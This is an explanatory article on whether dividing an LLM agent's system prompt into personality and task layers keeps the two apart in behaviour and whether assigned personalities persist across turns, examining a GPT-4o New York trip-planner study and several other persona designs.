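# Separating personality from task instructions in an agent's prompt, and whether the personality lasts through the conversation

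## What a task agent with an assigned personality is

A conversational agent is a program that helps people by exchanging messages with them in ordinary language. Many now run on a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The people who build an agent seldom alter the model itself. Instead, they write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. The prompt can give the agent a job, a personality or, very often, both.

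The designer of a travel assistant might want it to have a warm and talkative personality. The designer might also want it to collect five facts from the traveller (dates, budget, number of people, food restrictions and main interest), produce an itinerary from them, and then stop. The model receives both the personality and the task as sentences in the same prompt.

### How the model produces a reply

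A language model does not carry a conversation in its head from one reply to the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". In Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, the standard method is likewise to send the full conversation history with every request, although a newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes. So when the traveller writes a third message, the model's input consists of the system prompt, the first message, the first reply, the second message, the second reply and then the new message. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, put this in a formula:

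$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reply in round $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model with its learned parameters $\theta$, $p$ is the system message that assigns the personality, $h_{t-1}$ is all earlier messages and replies, and $u_t$ is the user's latest message.

The model therefore has to produce the assigned personality afresh in each reply, using the text of the prompt $p$ and the history $h$. The prompt stays the same length, but the history grows with every exchange and includes the agent's own earlier replies, in whatever style it wrote them. By the time the travel assistant reaches the itinerary, the sentence about warmth may be a small part of the text the model is working from.

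The system prompt usually comes first in the input. Anthropic also lets developers insert more system messages partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original ones. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, with models from GPT-6.2 onward, a request's top-level instructions go after the conversation, and developers who want reusable instructions at the front put them in a separate message there. Older experiments mostly assume that the system prompt comes first.

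Studies measure the length of a conversation in turns or rounds. A turn is one message from either side, and a round is a user message together with the reply to it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. The 28-turn conversations in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) therefore contain 14 rounds. If the travel assistant asks for one fact at a time and the traveller answers each question properly, the whole job takes six rounds, or twelve turns.

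### Persona, personality and the two parts of the prompt

A persona is any character, role or set of traits that a model is told to adopt. Leins and colleagues use the word for detailed descriptions of characteristics, expertise, behavioural tendencies and goals, and their own personas are students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assign fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000. Li and colleagues count any specific and coherent behaviour as a persona, including always answering in French or always with a haiku. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* that the literature also uses the word for a description of the user, to which the model adapts its answers. Only personas assigned to the model matter here, but these vary so much that a result about replying in French may not hold for warmth.

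Personality is narrower. *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022) summarises psychologists' definition of it as an individual's consistent and lasting patterns of behaviour, thought and emotion. The usual way to describe it is with the Big Five, traits that each person has to a greater or lesser degree. Openness is the tendency to be imaginative and curious; conscientiousness, to be orderly and disciplined; extraversion, to be sociable, assertive and cheerful; agreeableness, to be trusting, helpful and cooperative; and neuroticism, to be anxious and easily stressed. Many studies reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability.

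For a language model, "personality" refers to how its replies read. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* is based on the observation that the style of a model's responses can mimic human traits. This observation concerns only the text and leaves open what, if anything, lies behind it. The travel assistant should score high on agreeableness because it is warm and on extraversion because it is talkative. A person's personality is lasting by definition, but whether a model's personality lasts has to be checked.

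The personality layer is the part of the prompt that describes what the agent is like and how it speaks. The procedural layers, or task scaffolding, set the goal, the order of steps, the ending and the restrictions. For the travel assistant, "be warm and talkative" belongs to the personality layer, and the five facts, the itinerary and the instruction to stop belong to the procedural layers. Commercial guidance now recommends a similar layout. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes a template with separate headings for personality, goal, success criteria, constraints, output and stop rules, and warns that personality instructions should not replace clear goals or stopping conditions.

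Seeing what a personality layer does requires a no-persona baseline, which is the same model doing the same task with no persona assigned. In the formula of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the baseline has an empty $p$ because their system message contains only the persona. For a task agent, the designer would delete the personality layer and keep the procedural layers.

A baseline of this kind still has a manner, which comes from the model's training and differs between models. Rahman and Desai (2026) found in *Vibe Check* that GPT-4o and several other models of its generation scored near the top of the agreeableness scale without any personality prompt. OpenAI describes the default style of the later GPT-5.5 as efficient, direct and task-oriented. A warm travel assistant might therefore be hard to distinguish from the baseline on one model and easy on another.

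Persona drift is a change in the agent's behaviour away from the assigned persona as the conversation goes on. Leins and colleagues define it similarly, as a progressive divergence from the assigned role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) instead uses the term for a model's gradual movement away from the personality that its provider gave it. The two definitions can conflict. For example, a travel assistant that loses its warmth and falls back on the model's ordinary tone has drifted from its assigned persona but moved closer to the provider's.

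### Why designers and researchers want the division

A company may want the same booking procedure in a formal voice for business travellers and a chatty one for families. The hope is that if the personality sits in its own layer of the prompt, a writer can replace that layer without changing the rest or retesting the booking procedure from the beginning. OpenAI's developer tutorial *Shaping your agent’s personality* advises keeping personalities focused on "how the agent responds, not what it must do", and says developers can steer tone without interfering with task-specific instructions.

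The same tutorial, however, lists decision-making style among the things that a personality prompt controls. The GPT-5.5 guide distinguishes personality (how the assistant sounds) from collaboration style (which includes when it asks questions and when it makes assumptions), but its template puts both under the heading "Personality". One of its sample personality blocks has the model request clarification only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. With that block in its prompt, the travel assistant might well decide that it can do without the traveller's food restrictions, so an instruction in the personality layer can affect whether it collects five facts or four.

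Researchers want the division for a different reason, which is to know what caused a result. Suppose one group of travellers uses a warm assistant, another uses a reserved one, and the first group trusts its assistant more. If the two assistants did the same work, the warmth is a good candidate for the cause. If the warm one also asked a useful extra question or produced a fuller itinerary, the travellers may have been responding to better service. Rahman and Desai had people plan a day in New York with an assistant that had one of three personalities. They present their framework as a way to vary personality while holding task instructions constant.

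Keeping the task instructions constant does not guarantee that the agent's behaviour stays constant, and Rahman and Desai partly concede this. They list as a limitation that personality prompts may also change how much the agent praises, thanks or flatters the user, especially when agreeableness is high, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to personality alone.

### What scripted chatbots guaranteed

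Before language models, researchers wrote every chatbot message themselves, which was a more reliable way to keep the task the same across personalities. Völkel and colleagues built three chatbots for the messaging service Telegram, one meant to be introverted, one average and one extraverted. All three asked about stressful events, following an established questionnaire, and reported back to the user on the fourth day. Thirty-four people used each chatbot for four days.

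The researchers wrote the whole conversation for the average chatbot, then reworded it for the introverted and extraverted ones. The introverted chatbot used "transpire" or "occur" instead of "happen". The extraverted chatbot wrote longer messages, with emojis, stretched spellings such as "perfecttt" and asides like "You don't have to tell me anything twice". During a conversation, each chatbot picked its next message from a dictionary of prewritten texts. If a user departed from the planned conversation, it sent a stock reply to bring them back.

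With this design, the extraverted chatbot's personality could not make it skip a question or add a new one. The researchers did choose some differences in content, which they could list. Only the introverted chatbot asked users to set goals after the report, only the extraverted one added a summary in emojis, and the charts had different colours. The researchers also checked whether one version was easier to use, and the usability scores were nearly the same, at about 81, 80 and 79 out of 100 for the extraverted, average and introverted chatbots.

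The script also made the personality last through the conversation. Völkel and colleagues chose it over open conversation so that each chatbot would maintain its predefined personality. Because the messages were written in advance, an extraverted chatbot's last message is as extraverted as its writers made it.

A script does not determine how users will perceive an agent's personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, users rated the extraverted chatbot at 4.01 for extraversion, the average one at 3.41 and the introverted one at 3.32, with no statistically significant difference between the last two. The introverted chatbot followed its script but did not come across as introverted. Scripted agents are also inflexible. If a traveller asks one whether a museum is suitable for a toddler, it will answer only if someone anticipated the question.

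A language model can answer the question about the toddler, but using one means the designer gives up both guarantees. In the formula above, $p$ contains both the personality layer and the procedural layers, and the model computes each reply from all of it together. Nothing in $f_\theta$ reserves some words for manner and others for the task. Changing the personality layer also affects later replies. A warmer first reply becomes part of the history, and so does the traveller's answer to it, which may be longer or more lighthearted. After a few rounds, the warm assistant and the reserved one have inputs that differ in much more than the personality layer, even though their procedural layers still match word for word.

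The size of the resulting differences has to be measured. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), for example, compares a model's task performance with and without a Big Five personality prompt.

### Two questions

The first question is whether dividing a prompt into personality and task instructions also separates the two in the agent's behaviour. A designer can change the personality layer and leave every procedural sentence untouched, but the travel assistant may not keep collecting the same five facts and stopping at the same point. The second question is whether the personality lasts. Li and colleagues observed that people who write prompts implicitly assume the prompted behaviour will be stable for the whole conversation, and they set out to test this assumption because everyday experience suggested otherwise. Rahman and Desai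 answer yes to both questions in a single sentence about their New York trip planner, which may give the impression that one property follows from the other.

Whether an agent's personality lasts through the conversation is separate from whether it interferes with the task. A travel assistant could stay warm to its last message but chat so much about the traveller's plans that it never asks about the budget. Another could start in a friendly voice and collect all five facts exactly as the baseline would, but then deliver the itinerary in a flat tone.

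A researcher can also mistake a personality that has faded for one that is separate from the task instructions. An assistant whose personality has faded will do the task much as the baseline does, because little personality is left to interfere. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that replies from models with a persona grew more like baseline replies as conversations went on. A researcher who compared task behaviour only in the late rounds could therefore make this mistake. To rule it out, the researcher has to measure personality and task behaviour at the same points in the conversation.

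## A trip-planning prompt divided into personality and procedure

Rahman and Desai base both claims on their prompt design, which they say "cleanly separates personality manipulations from procedural scaffolding" and keeps personality expressions "active throughout the dialogue". An appendix gives the parts of the prompt, the task instructions, and the personality text for one trait at one level, so readers can check both claims against the wording the agent received.

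### The planner and its three personalities

The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Participants used it to plan a one-day summer trip to New York City by typing into a chat window with no buttons, menus or avatar. A sidebar listed seven subtasks: settle on a top priority, choose a neighbourhood, find a place to rest or stay, pick activities, decide how to get around, review the plan, and receive an itinerary with times from morning to night. The chat ended when the participant had completed all seven or after ten minutes.

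The study used three versions of the agent, one low on all of the Big Five traits, one medium and one high. Because it measured emotional stability instead of neuroticism, the low agent's assigned personality was anxious as well as reserved, disagreeable, disorganised and incurious. Rahman and Desai justify varying all five traits together by citing the participants' own personality scores, where a single underlying dimension, on which all five traits increased together, accounted for 34.3% of the variation. They acknowledge that this design prevents anyone from tracing a difference between the agents to a single trait.

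The method is called Trait Modulation Keys. Each trait at each level has two pieces of text: a Personality Key, which describes what the agent is like, and a Style Cues Key, which lists ways of writing. Five traits at three levels make 15 pairs, or 30 keys. A designer picks a level for each trait and puts the five matching pairs into the prompt. This allows 3⁵ = 243 personalities, including mixed ones, such as a very conscientious agent with little openness.

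The low and high Personality Keys use adjectives that psychologists have linked to each trait. Rahman and Desai found no such adjectives for the middle of the scale, so they wrote the medium keys from research on people with average or flexible traits. None of the keys includes a life story, as some earlier personality prompts did. Rahman and Desai quote an example in which the model lives with its parents and plays video games all day, and they considered this unsuitable for an assistant with a job to do. They added the Style Cues because, with earlier methods, a personality could be clear in questionnaire answers but uneven in other writing, such as a blog post.

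The published example is for an agent high in agreeableness. Its Personality Key begins "You are trustful, kind, considerate, and warm" and adds that the agent tries to cooperate and help. Many of the ten lines in the Style Cues Key concern only wording: softening suggestions with "perhaps" or "might", writing "let's" and "we", avoiding insults and absolute statements, and using a single exclamation mark for encouragement. Other lines require additional acts: thanking or praising the user where appropriate, asking permission before correcting them, and closing with encouragement or appreciation.

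So the personality layer covers decisions as well as tone. The prompt assigns communication style to the Style Cues and "behavioral decisions" to the Personality Key, so two agents could recommend different things. Yet Rahman and Desai, in a short summary on their university's website, describe the three agents as "differing only in conversational style intensity". The high-agreeableness key also includes explicit instructions to express praise and gratitude, which the researchers worried about as side effects.

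The two keys for a trait always change together, so the study cannot show whether the adjectives or the writing rules made the difference. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) separates such influences by varying personality, role and expressive style independently. A language model then rates the Big Five traits in the resulting dialogues.

### The parts of the prompt

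| Part | Contents | Connection with the personality |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The job, two priorities and a rule for ending replies | Puts the personality ahead of the planning steps |
| Personality Key | Five trait descriptions | Differs between agents |
| Style Cues Key | Five lists of writing rules | Differs between agents |
| Goal | Nine moves in a fixed order | None stated |
| Prompt Construction Rules | Formatting, opinions, off-task questions, alternatives | Off-task questions must match both keys; one opinion per completed step |
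| Conversation Flow | 26 lines, the last of which closes the chat | Eight places for an opinion |
| Restrictions | Internet access, prices, question marks | None stated |

Only the two sections of keys differ between the low, medium and high agents. This works as a division of text, because a designer could replace the high-agreeableness keys with low ones without changing any other line.

The nine moves in the Goal are the seven subtasks from the sidebar and two reflection questions with fixed wording. After the accommodation step, the agent asks whether the traveller remembers a place they stayed that stood out. After the review, it asks what they would be most excited to tell a friend about the plan. Both questions are small talk, since the itinerary does not depend on the answers. All three agents have to ask them, including the one whose keys describe someone with little interest in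 company, so the procedural layers add some sociability regardless of the agent's personality.

The Restrictions forbid mentioning live internet access, giving prices or ranking by cost, and using more than one question mark per message. The ban on prices is awkward for a personality built around helpfulness. Budget is the Goal's first example of a traveller's priority, but the agent can't give prices to a traveller who names it, however agreeable its personality is.

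### One planning step

The nine moves in the Conversation Flow take up 26 lines. In each of the first eight, the agent asks a question on one line, resolves or acknowledges the answer on the next, and gives an opinion on the third. The final move has no opinion line.

Lines 4 to 6 cover the choice of neighbourhood. The agent asks where in New York the traveller would like to be based. If she says only that she wants to be near the museums, the agent follows line 5 and suggests two or three neighbourhoods, then asks her to confirm one. Under one of the construction rules, it must also invite her to request alternatives whenever it presents options. A highly agreeable agent might write that "perhaps we could" look at the Upper East Side or Midtown, add that it is happy to find others, and ask whether the Upper East Side would suit her.

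Once she agrees, the agent follows line 6 and gives the opinion sentence. The agreeable agent might call the Upper East Side a lovely base for a day of museums, while a reserved and less friendly one might call it convenient. Neither opinion changes the plan, and under the construction rules the agent can't add another question to the opinion sentence. The agent then follows line 7 and asks what kind of lodging she wants.

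The same pattern continues to line 25, where the agent presents the full itinerary and asks for a final yes or no. If the traveller confirms, the agent ends the conversation with a "terminate chat" command. If the model follows this instruction, an agent's friendliness cannot prolong the chat after the confirmation. The sample closing in the high-agreeableness key includes an invitation to get in touch "anytime", even though the chat is about to end.

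### Where the procedure calls on the personality

The Role paragraph makes strictly following the assigned personality and style "Priority 1" and guiding the user through the steps "Priority 2". Every reply must end with a short emotional reaction. Together with the opinion lines and the rule that off-task questions must fit the keys, these instructions make the personality part of how the agent carries out the procedure.

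If a designer deleted the keys to build a no-persona baseline, the prompt's top priority would refer to two empty lists. The agent would still have to react emotionally in every reply and offer eight opinions, but nothing would indicate what kind. To get a neutral planner, the designer would also have to edit the Role, the construction rules and the Conversation Flow, whereas one personality can replace another without changes to the procedure.

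These instructions act as recurring cues, since each opinion line gives the agent another chance to write in character. A warm remark about the Upper East Side is also still in the model's input when it writes the itinerary. This differs from reinjection, in which a developer inserts the persona text again during the conversation, because the keys appear only once, at the start.

The cues could well help a personality last, but Rahman and Desai did not test their effect. A test would need a second planner with the same keys but no opinion lines or required emotional reactions. The cues may also pull some agents away from their assigned personality. An instruction to react emotionally does not specify the emotion, and GPT-4o tends towards warmth even without any keys. The low agent might add a cheerful ending to each reply only because it has to end with something.

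Rahman and Desai print two sample replies from each agent as illustrations. When a user asks about cultural activities in Manhattan, all three agents recommend a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art. The low agent uses 20 words, the medium agent 41 and the high agent 49. The high agent calls Manhattan "a cultural playground" and adds "How exciting!" When the user asks for more about the museum, all three mention Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol. The recommendations and main facts match while the manner differs, as a designer would hope, but two questions are a very small sample.

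Each of the six replies ends with a question, such as the low agent's "Interested?", rather than an emotional reaction. This does not prove that the planner ignored the rule, because the replies may come from a simpler prompt than the one in the user study. The replies still show why the rule is hard to follow, since an agent that needs an answer will naturally put its question last.

The low agent's replies are brief but polite and orderly, and nothing in them seems anxious or disagreeable. A reader could infer low extraversion from them but would have little reason to infer the other four low traits.

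### A collision over question marks

The high-agreeableness keys can conflict with the Restrictions. One style cue has the agent ask permission before offering a correction, with a question such as "May I suggest a small tweak?" The Restrictions allow only one question mark per message, so a message that asks permission this way can't include another question.

Suppose the traveller has chosen a museum at one end of the city and lunch at the other. At the review step, the agent has to present a summary and ask whether she is satisfied. It also has reason to suggest changing the lunch, and its style cue requires it to ask permission first. If it asks both questions in one message, it breaks the limit on questions per message. It could ask permission first and leave the satisfaction question for its next message, but that adds a round to a ten-minute chat. If it simply proposes a different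 restaurant, it stays within the limit but doesn't ask permission. It could also write the request without a question mark ("I'd like to suggest a small tweak, if you don't mind"), which would more or less satisfy both instructions.

"Priority 1" gives precedence to the style cue, but the limit on question marks has no stated exception. Rahman and Desai do not report how often the agent faced this conflict or how it responded. Their six sample replies each contain exactly one question mark, but none includes a correction. An agent whose keys lacked the permission cue would not face this conflict, so two agents with identical procedural layers could take a different number of rounds to complete the same review.

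### The questionnaire checks

Before the user study, Rahman and Desai checked the keys by having GPT-4o complete a self-report personality test under each of the 243 personalities. They used the Mini-IPIP, which has 20 items, four per trait, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. A trait's average counts as low below 2.33, high above 3.67 and medium in between. If the keys set extraversion to low, for example, an average of 1.5 matches the setting, but 2.5 doesn't because it counts as medium.

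Each of the 243 personalities had five traits, giving 1,215 targets. The model hit 1,122 of them (92.3%). All 93 misses were on traits that the keys had set to medium, so the model hit 312 of the 405 medium targets (77%) and all 810 low and high targets. No miss was more than half a point outside the medium range. Models are evidently less reliable at describing themselves as moderately friendly than as very friendly or very unfriendly, which is a weakness for this study because its main finding concerns the medium agent.

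A second, longer Big Five questionnaire gave almost the same results, with an average correlation of .989 between the two tests' scores for the same trait. Results from further questionnaires on mood, aggression, values and creativity also mostly fitted the assigned traits. For example, more agreeable personalities reported less physical aggression (a correlation of −.83). The researchers also expected agreeableness to correlate negatively with anger, but found almost no relation (−.03). They also tried the keys on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across the two models, the share of hits ranged from 83.3% for emotional stability to 96.5% for extraversion, and most misses again involved medium targets.

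The researchers ran the Mini-IPIP 40 more times on each of the three agents in the user study, which gave 200 trait scores per agent. The low and high agents each matched the target on all 200 scores, and the medium agent matched it on 180.

These checks show that the keys have a strong and repeatable effect on the model's answers about itself, but its behaviour in a conversation may differ. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) used a check closer to what users would see. Before the live study, the researchers generated replies from their extraverted, conscientious and neutral assistants and assessed whether the intended trait was visible in the style.

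### The study with 150 users

Rahman and Desai recruited 150 adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific and assigned 50 to each agent. Nearly three quarters said they were very or completely familiar with conversational agents. After the chat, participants rated the agent on intelligence, enjoyment, anthropomorphism (how humanlike it seemed), their intention to adopt it, trust and likeability.

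| | Low agent | Medium agent | High agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire targets hit | 200 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Participants who finished all subtasks | 44 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Turns, mean (standard deviation) | 24.6 (8.4) | 23.2 (4.6) | 23.3 (5.0) |
| Intelligence, mean, 1–5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Enjoyment, mean, 1–7 | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Anthropomorphism, mean, 1–5 | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
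| Intention to adopt, mean, 1–7 | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust, mean, 1–7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Likeability, median, 1–5 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 |

The medium agent did significantly better than the low agent on all six measures, but significantly better than the high agent only on intelligence and likeability. In Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* (2026), Desai says "Nobody likes a try-hard" to explain why the high agent did worse.

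The task went about equally well with all three agents. Of the 150 participants, 130 finished all seven subtasks, and the rest typically ran out of time before they had a complete itinerary. The medium agent had the fewest finishers, but chance could easily produce a gap of three or four people. If each turn is a single message, the conversations averaged about twelve rounds of question and answer. The nine moves require at least nine rounds, or 18 turns, so the typical participant needed only a few more.

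Similar turn counts are not enough to ensure that personality, rather than different amounts of engagement, explains the ratings, as Rahman and Desai argue they do. Two conversations of 24 turns can differ in how much advice they contain, how long the messages are and how often the agent praises the user. The low agent's conversations also varied much more in length than the others, with a standard deviation of 8.4 turns against about 5, so some participants may have had a rather different experience with it. The completion figures show that none of the personalities seriously disrupted the task, but not whether each agent confirmed every step, asked both reflection questions and kept to one question mark.

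The low agent's completion figure is particularly hard to interpret. Its keys described someone low in conscientiousness, yet it helped 44 of 50 people through a long and strictly ordered procedure. The procedural layers may have kept the personality from affecting the task, as the designers intended. Or the low conscientiousness may have shown clearly in the questionnaire but barely in the chat. The study has no measure of the agent's conscientiousness during the task that could show which explanation is right.

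### Whether the personality stayed active

The claim that personality expressions remain active "throughout the dialogue" needs evidence from different points in the dialogue. Rahman and Desai take the 40 questionnaire runs to confirm stable profiles and consistent behaviour "across the interaction sequence", but the runs took place outside the trip-planning chats. They show that a model with the same keys gives similar answers each time it takes the test, but not how it writes after ten rounds of discussing neighbourhoods, hotels and museums.

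The participants' ratings do not fill the gap, because each person rated the agent only once, after the chat, and no one scored the planner's replies turn by turn. Participants also did not rate the agent's Big Five traits, whereas Völkel and colleagues had users rate their scripted chatbots' extraversion. The ratings are a poor substitute for trait scores, because the low agent, with every trait at its minimum, and the high agent, with every trait at its maximum, did not differ significantly on any of the six measures.

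Of the 150 participants, 114 left written comments. One found the low agent "a little flat", and another thought it didn't have much of a personality. A participant who had the high agent called its personality "exhausting" and compared it to a "teenage cheerleader". Comments like these show that the keys affected the real conversations enough for some users to notice, which the questionnaires could not establish. The comments fit extraversion well, but those quoted about the low agent do not describe anxiety or carelessness.

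They also lack information about timing, so an overall impression formed after ten minutes could have come from a personality that lasted or from one that faded. A participant might have found the high agent exhausting because it was excited in every message, or because it was so excited in the first three that the impression stuck. Someone who called the low agent flat might not have noticed if it grew friendlier towards the end.

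Fading would be easiest to detect in the low agent. When GPT-4o took the Mini-IPIP 30 times without any keys, it averaged 5.00 for agreeableness, 4.68 for openness, 4.38 for emotional stability and 4.33 for conscientiousness. Its extraversion, at 3.65, was just below the high range. On this evidence, the model's ordinary personality is close to the high agent's. If the assigned personalities faded, the high agent's replies might therefore change very little, while the low agent should become noticeably warmer and more talkative.

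The prompt gives some reason to expect the personality to last. The conversations were short, averaging about twelve messages from the agent, and the eight opinion lines would affect up to two thirds of those messages. But this is a prediction from the design, which the researchers could have tested by comparing the agents' early and late replies.

### The match between user and agent

Part of the analysis assumes that the personality lasted. Rahman and Desai wanted to know whether people prefer an agent whose personality resembles their own, so they gave each participant an alignment score:

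$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}(P_i - C_i)^2}}{\sqrt{80}}$$

Here $P_i$ is the participant's score on trait $i$, and $C_i$ is the agent's, which they set at 1 for the low agent, 3 for the medium agent and 5 for the high agent. The difference on each trait is at most 4, so the five squared differences add up to at most 80 and the score runs from 0 to 1. A participant with 3 on every trait would have a perfect score of 1 with the medium agent and about 0.5 with either of the others.

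The values 1, 3 and 5 are the most common scores from the questionnaire checks, and they stay fixed for the whole conversation. If the low agent became friendlier over time, the formula would overstate its distance from an agreeable participant later in the conversation.

Participants with higher alignment scores gave higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations from .23 to .30. But alignment depended heavily on which agent a person had. The median score was about .72 with the medium agent, .54 with the high one and .30 with the low one. People may have liked the medium agent because it resembled them or because it was pleasant to deal with. Once the researchers controlled for the agent, alignment explained at most another 2.5% of the variation in any rating, a statistically significant amount only for trust, and barely so (p = .049).

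### Later uses of the keys

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, later used the keys for a different task, a voice assistant that gives older adults reminders and emergency alerts and explains why it gave them. Each version of the assistant had one trait, agreeableness or extraversion, set low or high. The 140 participants judged its explanations in interactive storyboards. They rated the highly agreeable version more favourably whichever source it cited. Whether an explanation drew on current readings from the home or on earlier conversations mattered more with the less extraverted version.

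This supports the division in practice, since the researchers could reuse a method for writing personalities with entirely new task content. It also shows that keeping manner and content in separate layers does not make their effects on people independent. The study does not test whether a personality lasts through a long task conversation, because participants watched the assistant interact with a fictional older man instead of talking to it themselves.

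Rahman and Desai (2026) are more cautious about persistence in *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents*, a proposal for agents that adapt to the situation, than in the trip-planning study. They write that "sustained mid-range control and role fidelity remain challenging", which applies directly to the medium agent that participants in the earlier study liked best. Their proposed system, which they have so far only sketched, would choose a persona and a level for each trait before every turn. A coaching agent could be organised while the user sets a goal and more enthusiastic when the user makes progress. The purpose is to suit the moment, but such an agent would also rely less on a personality assigned at the start lasting the whole conversation.

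## Other ways to keep personality apart from procedure

The trip planner puts personality and procedure in separate sections of one prompt. Other designers have separated a character from the instructions for a single turn, or split personality and procedure between two files, between the prompt and the user, or between two models. Each reply must both do the job and sound like the character, so something always has to cross the boundary. The designs differ in what they pass across it deliberately and what crosses unintentionally.

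### Layers within one prompt

Visitors to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library can question a digital Roosevelt, which answers aloud in the first person. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes the digital Roosevelt's system prompt as a set of layers. The innermost layer, the persona core, sets Roosevelt's voice, values and choice of words. Around it, a behaviour layer sets the scene and the conventions for taking turns, an audience layer has one version for adults and another for children, and an interface layer fixes the format of the model's input and output. The museum can therefore switch to the children's version without changing the persona core.

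Besides personality, the core also includes rules about modern words and topics to avoid, contested history, factual honesty and visitors who try to override the prompt. Some of these rules are specific to Roosevelt, who died in 1919 and shouldn't mention television, but others would suit any exhibit. If a museum replaced the whole core with one for Abraham Lincoln, it would lose the protection against manipulation unless it copied those rules into the new text.

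The model's output also combines personality and procedure. For each turn, the model writes one structured object with five fields, and the exhibit speaks only the first. The other four record whom the reply addresses, what to remember, whether the turn is over and whether the reply needs more material from the archive. Wang and colleagues generate the speech and the control fields in one call to save time, so the persona text is in the prompt when the model decides whether to search the archive. They acknowledge that the model may skip a search it needs. A persona written to sound certain could conceivably make this more likely.

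Curators can edit the persona text without a programmer, but an edit takes effect only in sessions that start afterwards. The exhibit runs one session all day, so if a curator corrects Roosevelt's tone at noon, the change might not reach visitors until staff start a new session. The software hides earlier visitors' conversations from the model and periodically clears the transcript. It does this for privacy and speed, but it also keeps a day's worth of history from accumulating after the persona text.

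The prompt also contains a few sample exchanges, which Wang and colleagues found more reliable than abstract style rules for controlling tone, sentence length and rhythm. Explicit limits on length and on the number of questions keep Roosevelt from sounding like a wordy modern assistant. These findings come from running the exhibit, which nearly 5,000 people used in its first two weeks, not from a controlled comparison. How often Roosevelt says something anachronistic is not yet known.

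*Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) divides the prompt for a simulated person into modules. One such person is Sarah, a 17-year-old at risk of suicide whom clinicians practise interviewing. The personality module covers what Sarah openly expresses, what she reveals only under certain conditions, and motives that influence her answers but that she must never state. A separate control module contains a turn counter, a series of stages, rules for moving between them, and rules against breaking character. The counter is part of the prompt, so the model has to count the turns itself.

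Suppose a character starts guarded and becomes cooperative after ten turns, or earlier if the clinician is patient. The stage rule is procedural, but its purpose is to change how the character behaves, so a designer couldn't reuse it for someone who talks freely from the first message. Speaking style is also split between modules. Dror and colleagues put emotional tone in the personality module, but they put vocabulary, sentence length and questioning style under interaction structure, along with the opening scene and the number of turns. A designer who replaced only the personality module would give the new character the old one's vocabulary.

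Sarah's one reported conversation lasted 49 turns. When the user switched from Hebrew to English partway through, she hesitated ("I...okay") and carried on in character. Dror and colleagues attribute this to the control module's rule against abandoning the role. But they did not run the same character from a plain prompt, and the user was the character's developer, so the module's contribution is unknown.

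### A fixed character with new instructions each turn

The Roosevelt prompt stays the same throughout a session. *Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik et al., 2026) combines a fixed description of each character with new instructions for every turn. It describes a simulated group chat where children aged 9 to 11 practise handling an argument. In the chat, a boy called Sagi refuses to invite his friend Reut to a "boys only" birthday party. The child using the system joins the conversation, and a mentor called Lilo coaches them.

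Each of the three characters has its own static prompt. When the child writes a message, another model, the orchestrator, chooses which characters answer and how difficult they are. The system then fills in the chosen character's prompt with the child's name, age and gender, the difficulty level, the orchestrator's reasons for choosing that character, and the relevant part of the conversation. If the child makes two or three constructive suggestions in a row, the orchestrator lowers the difficulty by one level, which makes Sagi more willing to compromise without changing his static prompt.

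The difficulty level is also the main way procedure gets mixed with personality, because it largely sets how stubborn Sagi is, and stubbornness is his most obvious trait. Over 26 logged sessions, the orchestrator set the highest of four levels on 85 turns and the lowest on 47. A researcher who saw Sagi soften towards the end of a chat might mistake a change in his instructions for persona drift. Procedure also appears in the static prompts, which contain educational objectives and rules for adapting to the child as well as personality.

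Elbaum and colleagues control which messages each character receives. Sagi and Reut do not receive the mentor's messages, so they seem like independent children who don't know about the coaching. The filter also removes a source of imitation, because the mentor's careful, encouraging language is never in the prompt for Sagi's replies. Sagi and Reut also do not receive any of the child's messages that the system has flagged as abusive.

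A single turn can require several model calls, which may slow the chat down, but each call has a short prompt about one character. Elbaum and colleagues expected this to help the model stay in character, though they did not compare it with one long prompt for all three characters. Most of the children they interviewed thought Sagi and Reut sounded like real children, but one found them too stubborn, because he can usually persuade his real friends. The design makes it hard to tell whether he was objecting to Sagi's personality or to the difficulty setting.

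### Persona and rules in separate files

OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, keeps the persona, boundaries and tone in a file called SOUL.md and the operating instructions in another called AGENTS.md. A user who wants a blunter agent can add "skip filler" to SOUL.md without changing the rules for group chats in AGENTS.md. Two agents can also use copies of the same AGENTS.md and have different personalities.

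This separation largely disappears for the model when a session begins. *Nurture-First Agent Development* (Zhang, 2026) explains that OpenClaw loads both files into the system prompt every session, where they constrain everything the agent does. *Workspace Structure*, a guide to OpenClaw's code, lists AGENTS.md before SOUL.md in the assembled prompt. The model therefore receives persona and rules one after the other in a single text, much as in the trip planner's prompt.

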